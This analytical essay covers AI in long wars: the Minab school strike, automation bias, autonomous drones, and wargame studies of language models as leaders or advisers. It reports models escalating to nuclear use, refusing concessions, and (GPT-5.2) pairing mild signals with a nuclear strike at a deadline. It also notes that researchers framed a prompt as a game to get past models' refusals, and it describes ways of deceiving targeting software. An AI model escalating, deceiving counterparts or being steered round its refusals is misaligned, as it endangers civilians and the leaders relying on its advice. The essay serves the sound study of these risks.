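The school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images from about 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed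 the building several times, but nobody corrected the school's record in the database.

Accounts of AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran have shifted. Officials first told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, as Gizmodo noted, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the early speculation about AI as wrong. In July, CNN's sources said the targeting platform had displayed alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

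In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators examining a strike on an Iranian school had found overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the findings. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected it to flag stale intelligence about the school, but it did not. The regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, which include several failures besides overreliance on AI.

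Bloomberg's account of what Maven failed to flag is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of ignored alerts, unless the two accounts concern different checks. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data, but after the strike Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies.

The false entry was years old, and it could have led to the same strike in a war planned entirely by hand. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an even closer case, because American databases still had the embassy at its old address. Three Chinese journalists died, and many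 people in China never believed it was a mistake.

At Minab, AI most likely contributed by helping planners work through targets faster than anyone checked the records for those targets. In a war with China, one bad entry among thousands could lead to a strike on something Beijing considers off limits, and Chinese leaders would have even less reason to accept an apology than they did in 1999, after the United States bombed their embassy in Belgrade.

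### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is strongest when people are rushed or unsure. In an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues (2024), volunteers saw eight pictures for less than a second each, each marked as an enemy or an ally. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to decide whether to fire a missile at it. After they chose, a robot gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. The volunteers were not soldiers, and they had only a brief memory of the pictures to rely on.

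Experts also defer too much to AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy dropped from 82 to 46 per cent. In a larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and further knowledge reduced this excess trust. An army that rushes recruits through a short course on AI may therefore make them especially likely to defer to it too much, because they will have little experience of the task and only a little knowledge of AI.

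The number of bad targets that get through a review can be written as

*B* = *N* × *e* × *m*,

where *N* is the number of proposed targets, *e* is the share that are wrong and *m* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a staff reviews 100 targets, 5 per cent of them wrong, and misses a fifth of the errors. One bad target gets through. If AI raises the number to 1,000 and cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, but hurried reviewers now miss half the errors, ten get through. The system has become more accurate, yet it produces ten times as many mistaken strikes. The number per 1,000 targets is the same as before, but in a war between nuclear powers a single mistake could be enough to cause escalation.

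Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Newer systems are probably much better, but a reviewer who has just approved 500 correct suggestions will find it harder to stay alert for the one that is wrong. Requiring a human to approve each step doesn't solve this problem. As Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a human was in charge when the chatbot misread the Chinese ship's cargo.

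### Jamming and autonomous drones in Ukraine

At first, pilots flew most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching their video over a radio link. Both armies learned to jam the link, especially near the target, where the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. Drone makers responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target, and the drone tracks it and steers towards it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

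The pilot of such a drone still chooses the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets itself. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in that month's attack on Russian bombers had switched to AI control when they lost their signal.

Russia and Ukraine each made their drones less dependent on pilots because the other side was jamming them, and years of war gave both armies time for many rounds of jamming and adaptation. Both armies also control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, so jamming does not push every drone towards autonomy. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

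Autonomy makes some limits harder to keep. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone may stray across a border with no one able to turn it back, and the country it enters has to guess whether someone sent it on purpose. About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course, while Poland's government called the incursion deliberate.

### What years of fighting do to crews and checks

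In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, in the Red Sea, launched two missiles at two friendly Super Hornet fighters within about a minute, hitting the first and missing the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second crew were ready to eject when the missile passed behind them.

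The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. A legal officer in the strike group was the first outside the ship to notice friendly markings on one of the supposed missiles. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Marine Corps Times (2025) reported. Navy investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

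The *Gettysburg*'s combat system is automated but is not AI. Its crew acted on a wrong identification, which could happen just as easily with AI. The incident is weak evidence about the effect of years of fighting, because Janes reports that the strike group had entered the Red Sea only about a week earlier. Fatigue may still have contributed, since the group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones.

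The US Navy's collisions of 2017 are better evidence of slow decline, though they happened in peacetime. Two destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships within ten weeks, and 17 sailors died. After years of heavy demand, crews based in Japan were missing training so that they could stay at sea. The Government Accountability Office found that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruisers and destroyers based there had expired by June 2017.

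Checks on AI can relax much faster, in weeks rather than years if a report by the magazine +972 is right. The magazine reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers had begun to rely on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, after a sample of its results proved about 90 per cent accurate. It said that some officers then spent only about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts verified targets independently.

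Relying on AI can also erode skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies detected growths in 22 per cent of patients when they worked without it, down from 28 per cent before AI was introduced. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. In a long war, analysts who joined in the third year might never learn to build a target file without software, and would struggle if a cyberattack shut it down. Skills can also fade without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of fighting terrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

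Targeting software can also improve during a war, because engineers can retrain it on new images. By late 2024 one Ukrainian organisation had collected about two million hours of drone video that could be used for this. In the formula above, the share of wrong targets, *e*, may therefore fall as a war goes on, while the share that reviewers miss, *m*, rises. Nobody has measured which of the two changes faster.

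### Enemies who learn to fool the software

A long war gives each side time to study the other's AI. In a 2023 book, the analyst Paul Scharre described a test in which American engineers filmed Marines walking around to train a camera system to detect approaching people. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the software had learned to recognise people walking. Retraining could fix that weakness, but the enemy would then look for another.

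Russia put car tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023, and an American military technology chief later described this as an attempt to confuse image-matching software. If a language model draws on public sources, as the chatbot in the ship incident did, an enemy or a third party of the kind Johnson worries about could mislead it by posting false shipping records or news stories.

Deception weakens the case that AI will reduce miscalculation, because the information AI analyzes gets less reliable as the war goes on. Deception can also hide restraint, since a government that fills its bases with decoys and conceals its real launchers cannot easily show its enemy that it has kept those launchers at home.

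### Chinese firms and American deployments

Companies in countries that are not fighting can also supply this kind of intelligence. Around the start of the war with Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite images in which AI had labelled American aircraft, warships and air-defence batteries across the Middle East. A few years earlier, only a handful of governments could have produced such a survey.

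It is hard to know whether the Chinese government had approved the images or Iran used them to plan its attacks. That uncertainty resembles the deniability that helped limit the Korean War. Washington could treat MizarVision as a private business and avoid a quarrel with Beijing. But if a missile killed many Americans at a base that the company had just mapped, the same images could look like Chinese participation in the war.

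American companies had already done something similar for Ukraine. In March 2025 the US government briefly suspended Ukraine's access to images from the satellite company Maxar, which showed that a government can cut off such help. If Beijing has similar power over its own companies, Washington may hold it responsible for what they publish.

Public images can also reduce the danger of surprise. If anyone can see American aircraft gathering, a government is less likely to mistake a normal deployment for a secret attack force. But in a war over Taiwan, the same images would make ships and aircraft easier to find and hit, which would give both sides more reason to strike first.

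### When autonomous systems meet

Opposing autonomous systems can interact in ways neither side planned. For example, two hostile navies might send uncrewed boats into the same strait. Both program their boats to follow intruders, call for support if outnumbered, and treat jamming as the start of an attack. One boat follows another, and both call for support. More boats arrive and their radios interfere, which the software on both sides mistakes for jamming, so the boats open fire. Each rule makes sense on its own, but nobody has tested them together because neither navy would show its software to the other.

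Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. That afternoon a trading program began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of contracts tied to share prices. It set its selling speed according to the recent volume of trading, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period the other programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings barely changed. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level. It began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

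No one could pause a war for both navies in this way, or undo a sinking the way the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. But boats move far more slowly than trades, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. Commanders can also insist that a person approve the first shot, though they would have a reason to drop that rule if an enemy were fast enough to exploit the delay. No runaway clash between autonomous weapons is known so far, so the concern rests on argument and on this analogy.

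In a long war, each navy would gain experience with the other's machines, which should make surprises rarer. But both would keep updating their software, as drone makers in Ukraine do, so an encounter that ended harmlessly in March might go very differently if repeated in June.

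## What simulated crises show about AI advice

Armed forces also want language models to help commanders and political leaders decide what to do next. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project in which models are meant to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames, starting with the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Some officers already use public chatbots. The general commanding American forces in South Korea told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

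Nobody knows how AI advice would affect a war between major powers, so the evidence comes from simulated crises. In most of them, language models play the leaders rather than advising them, which tests the models' choices but not whether people would follow their advice.

### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, starting from calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated over the 14 days. Sudden jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

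The most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human ratings of its answers. This suggests that such training makes models more restrained, but the comparison rests on one model. A model also wrote the account of each day's events, which adds noise. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), newer AI referees with full discretion judged the same moves twice and changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes.

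Simulations without human players cannot show whether AI models escalate more than people would. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats. In the first of two moves, the players advise the president on when to open fire and how to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats, and the players recommend a response.

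The models matched the experts in how often they chose about half of the 21 possible actions. They were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

The simulated discussions may matter more for advice than the choices. The imaginary advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they recommended. A leader who asked one of these models for a range of opinions would have got the same opinion from several imaginary advisers. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to improve on this, and the three they tested are now old.

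### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran much longer games with newer models. Each game was between two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions were a modern version of Kahn's ladder. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 as the start of tactical nuclear use, but the models were given only descriptions of the actions. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side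 whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

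GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated the action it had chosen. It had chosen a final nuclear warning, which scores 950, in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, which scores 725, in the other. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but in his main account he attributes the outcome to the accidents. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and an accident that does little harm in a conventional war can be fatal to a side that is already firing nuclear weapons.

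Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

For a long war, the models' failure to make concessions may be more worrying than the nuclear strikes. Wars often drag on because no side will concede anything, and the Korean armistice became possible only after China gave way over prisoners. An adviser that never suggested concessions would make such a settlement harder to reach. But the concessions available in Payne's simulation seem to have been unilateral, while governments usually concede something in return for something else, so the models may have been rejecting unilateral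 concessions rather than compromise.

### What deadlines did

Nine of Payne's games had no stated deadline and ran for at most 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in the open-ended games, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 in the games with deadlines. Claude's median peak score was around 850 in both. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all its open-ended games but won three-quarters of those with deadlines.

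GPT-5.2's two accidents inflate the second figure a little, because it played only eight games with deadlines. Scoring them at the level it had chosen lowers the median from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines involved different crises from those without. In Payne's breakdown, GPT-5.2's open-ended games were disputes about a shift in power or the credibility of an alliance, while its deadline games were about resources, a military standoff, the survival of a regime and the fear of a first strike. A leader whose regime is about to fall has reason to take risks even without a deadline. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the crisis, but thinks time pressure explains the change better because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even in the contest over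 resources, where less was at stake than survival, which gives his explanation some support. Running the same crisis many times with and without a deadline would settle the question.

Long wars rarely have a set end date, but leaders can come to believe they face a deadline. In 1941, Japan's leaders counted the months until their oil would run out. In January 1917, Germany's leaders planned to force Britain to make peace before its next harvest. A government today might count how long its missiles will last. If deadlines do change what models recommend, an AI adviser that has urged restraint for two years could propose something drastic once its users tell it that time is running out. Neither prewar tests nor those two years of use would have revealed this.

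The deadline may be wrong, as Germany's may have been. If German leaders had asked a model how to win before the summer, they would probably have received an answer to that question, when the more useful one was whether they had to win by then. Models could also create deadlines by giving leaders a precise date when their interceptors will run out, even though the real date depends on choices nobody has made yet.

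One of Payne's games shows how a record of restraint can mislead the other side. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 made threats and then acted mildly. Based on this gap between its words and actions, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort. But on turn 19, facing the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose the campaign of nuclear strikes. A long war produces much evidence of this kind. NATO governments learned over years how Russia reacted to each new weapon, and a model given the same record might well predict another mild reaction, even if the Russian front were about to collapse.

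Drinkall provides some evidence on the effect of time itself. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose strikes whose average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. But the wars had already escalated by the late turns, so the rise could come from the state of the war rather than its length, as with the real wars discussed earlier.

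### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used standalone prompts instead of an interactive game, which let them collect far more data. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Chinese models, answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times.

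In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, so an average score would have been misleading.

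The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. An impatient staff could therefore repeat a question until it got the advice it wanted. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one such recommendation.

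The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the wording did. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, for example. But if American officials used a model to predict North Korea's behaviour, they might mistake a stereotype from the model's training data for intelligence about the country.

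The added sentences said that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. They increased the rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The change was not significant for the other five models. These increases are small next to GPT-5.2's jump in Payne's deadline games, which suggests that the mention of survival alone did not cause that jump. This is only a hint, because the two tests differ in so many ways.

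Restraint in a crisis also didn't make a model more willing to accept limits on weapons. Claude was one of the least forceful models on escalation but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. The fixed answer choices may partly explain this. When the researchers re-ran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of the 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions. This adds to the suspicion that the models in Payne's study were willing to bargain in ways his menu didn't let them show.

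### The same model in different games

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2. In this experiment, a model advises a country in the last round of what the prompt presents as a game. Only that country has nuclear weapons, launching them guarantees victory, and the enemy cannot retaliate. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expect to win. The prompt never mentions civilians. GPT-5.2's results across the three studies are hard to summarize in one number.

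| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a single crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Lead a nuclear power against the clock | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

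Jensen counts answers and Payne counts games, which explains some of the gap between their results. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. That is still far below 100 per cent, so most of the difference must come from the task the model was given and the information it had about the situation.

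Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's advice. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time when it was already winning comfortably. It launched 93 per cent of the time when told to do all its analysis in English, the language it was already working in, and 37 per cent when told to do the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most cases whatever the language. Still, American and Japanese officers planning a joint operation could put the same question to the same model and get opposite advice.

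Goals may matter even more than wording. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the models set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the models were at first more restrained than Payne's because they had no set goals or because they could write their own moves.

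If goals drive escalation, long wars are a bad time to rely on AI advice, because war aims tend to grow with losses. A government that began by defending a border and now wants to disarm its enemy would give its models the new aim, and their advice would become more aggressive without any change in the software.

Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt describes a crisis. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ran 3,604 games about American pressure on Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt treated American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation returned to roughly the normal level. The games had no nuclear options, so they don't show what newer models would do with nuclear weapons.

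### Making models more restrained

The same sensitivity gives users a way to restrain a model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and adding a few lines to the prompt, both of which an officer with no technical training could do.

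| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

A general summary of the research helped very little, but asking the model to work through the problem itself helped a lot. The instruction to think about de-escalation also cut nuclear actions from about six in ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature.

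The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. One model played all eight countries, so every country got the calming instruction, including the potential enemies. In a real war, only one side would get it. The other side might then take advantage, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's open-ended games after learning that it would hold back. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

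Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often. For this model in this game, that answer was fairly mild, but if a model's most likely answer is to launch, a lower temperature would make it launch more often.

Even with these changes, escalation rose over the 14 days, though by the last day it was about 40 per cent lower than without them. The instructions also work only while they remain in the prompt. In the third year of a war, a staff that blamed its losses on timid advice could delete the instructions in a few seconds.

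### Human players with AI tools

The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study played a game from a series at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The archive entry by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, records sessions from August 2023 to November 2024, with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. The organisers told some teams that the new AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was less so, and they varied how well its crew had trained. Neither factor significantly changed what the teams recommended. With only 48 teams, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but people choosing how to use a weapon ought to care a good deal about how often it is wrong.

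Keating, a journalist, joined a later session as one of China's top military leaders. His team had an AI system that could run the defences of a whole fleet and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. The players turned it on but insisted on giving the final order before it fired. All the other groups did the same, however bad the crisis became. The script had the system malfunction and kill American troops anyway, so this failure is not evidence of how often real systems would fail. The players' choice is better evidence, and it suggests that officials are reluctant to let AI decide when to fire. But a person who gives the final order can still be subject to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

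Experienced players may also pay little attention to the other side's AI. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, people with at least ten years in national security played crisis games in early 2023 with different information about how far a rival power had adopted AI. These differences had no observable effect on their strategy. This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that fear of a rival's AI makes people rush. But the players knew only that the enemy had AI and did not see it find their forces week after week.

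A game at George Mason University came closer to testing advice. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a human security council and an AI council that each played against the same human team representing China. The humans made a few large decisions, while the AI council produced long lists of recommendations. Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar when their models simulated a discussion before choosing. Doing many things at once gives the enemy more to misread, and a leader who meant to send one clear signal might not notice that one of the recommendations contradicted it.

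### From a game to a real war

Models assigned a role in a simulation may be acting out a character. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and models playing that leader described unpredictability as a weapon. Even Claude did so, though Payne saw this as mainly Gemini's style. Touchent presented the decision as a game because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. A president who asked directly might get a refusal, which could create a useful pause or could just lead the staff to switch to a model that would answer.

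Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, think models escalate because their training data contains a lot about deterrence theory and coercion and much less about de-escalation. If so, using invented countries may make the problem worse. A model's only information about "State Alpha" comes from the prompt, so it has little else to draw on except Cold War theory. With real countries it can also draw on their policies and history, and Jensen and colleagues' results show how much that can change the answer.

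No game is nearly as long as a real war. Payne's longest lasted 40 turns, and a three-year war has more than a thousand days. Payne's models remembered recent moves better than old ones. A real staff could give its model a full record of the war, which might make its advice steadier or obscure the important facts. An army would probably replace its model several times in three years. Payne's three models behaved very differently, so an update could change the advice a government receives in the middle of a war. The enemy would see only that its opponent had started to behave differently, and might look for a political reason.

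Human control is the strongest reason not to take the nuclear rates literally. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a launch, and that the real danger is that AI will make people more likely to start a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. But leaders usually choose from the options their staff give them. If a model adds a nuclear threat to those options in a fifth of crises, officials will discuss nuclear threats more often, even if they reject most of them.

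How much this matters depends on who else is advising the decision-makers. Advisers who learned their jobs without AI will say so when a recommendation looks foolish, but few of them may remain years into a war. A better experiment would give human teams a model's advice over many sessions, change the model or the deadline partway through, and count how often the players still rejected the advice.

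## AI in nuclear warning, tracking and threats

AI can affect a nuclear decision even if it doesn't recommend what to do. Armed forces could use it to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, or make a nuclear threat harder to take back. No war between major powers has tested any of these uses, so the evidence comes from physics, past hunts for missiles and submarines, and surveys.

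Work on AI inside American nuclear systems seems modest so far. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that it is a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that safeguards are nonetheless not keeping up. AI built for conventional war can also threaten nuclear forces, because software that finds conventional launchers can find nuclear ones too.

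### Finding mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons survive an attack because they are either too well protected to destroy or too well hidden to find. *AI and ISR*, an online essay on AI and surveillance, calls hiding the cheaper method. A silo needs a great deal of concrete and steel, while a launcher in a forest is protected as long as the enemy doesn't know its location.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) compares the search for such launchers to the phone apps that American car insurers offer. The app learns how a customer drives, so the insurer can tell when a teenager has taken the wheel. AI could similarly learn the habits of a missile brigade by combining satellite images, drone video and data from hacked phones. It might notice, for instance, that a certain fuel lorry always leaves the base an hour before the launchers do.

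The speed of image analysis matters as much as the detail in the images. A launcher that moves at speed *v* for a time *t* after a satellite photographs it could be anywhere in an area of up to π(*vt*)². At 40 km/h, if analysts take four hours to spot the launcher in the photograph, that area is about 80,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Austria. If software spots it in ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads and rivers narrow the search further.

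The hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 shows how hard it can be to destroy mobile launchers. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Scud targets. Aircrews saw 42 launches but could aim at the launcher in only eight cases, and a later US Air Force survey found no proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Some of the launchers that pilots claimed to have hit were probably lorries or decoys. Sensors are far better today, but so are decoys, and China can also hide launchers in tunnels. If 100 launchers move among 300 decoys and software can't tell them apart, an attacker needs four times as many missiles as it would for the launchers alone. After weeks of war, it may not have that many left.

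In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could make it practical to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once. The standard for success is very high. Even if an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives, assuming the chances are independent. They may not be, because breaking an enemy code could expose every launcher on the same day.

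### Why submarines are harder to find

Radar barely penetrates seawater and light fades within a few hundred metres, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, and apparently neither crew had detected the other.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American officials, takes up the possibility that AI could one day make the oceans transparent. The equation that engineers use for passive sonar shows what better software could contribute. In decibels, a sensor detects a submarine when

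SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT,

where SL is the submarine's noise, TL the loss on the way to the sensor, NL the background noise, AG the gain from combining many microphones, and DT the margin needed to recognise the signal. AI can lower DT, and it may raise AG a little. It cannot make the submarine louder or recover a sound that never reached the sensor.

If sound spreads evenly in all directions, transmission loss (TL) grows as 20 log₁₀ *r*, where *r* is the distance. An improvement of 6 decibels therefore doubles a sensor's range and quadruples the area it covers. If the range rose from 2 to 4 kilometres, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take about 20,000 sensors instead of 80,000, which is still too many to be practical. The gain could be larger in some layers of water, where sound carries much further, but those layers also carry more background noise.

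A navy can avoid searching the whole ocean by waiting outside a port or a strait and following the submarines that come out. The United States did this in the Cold War with seabed microphones and its own submarines. In 1969 one of these submarines, the *Lapon*, trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines and kept many of them in defended waters near home. AI will probably help searchers most when they already know roughly where to listen.

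### What a government might do if it fears being found

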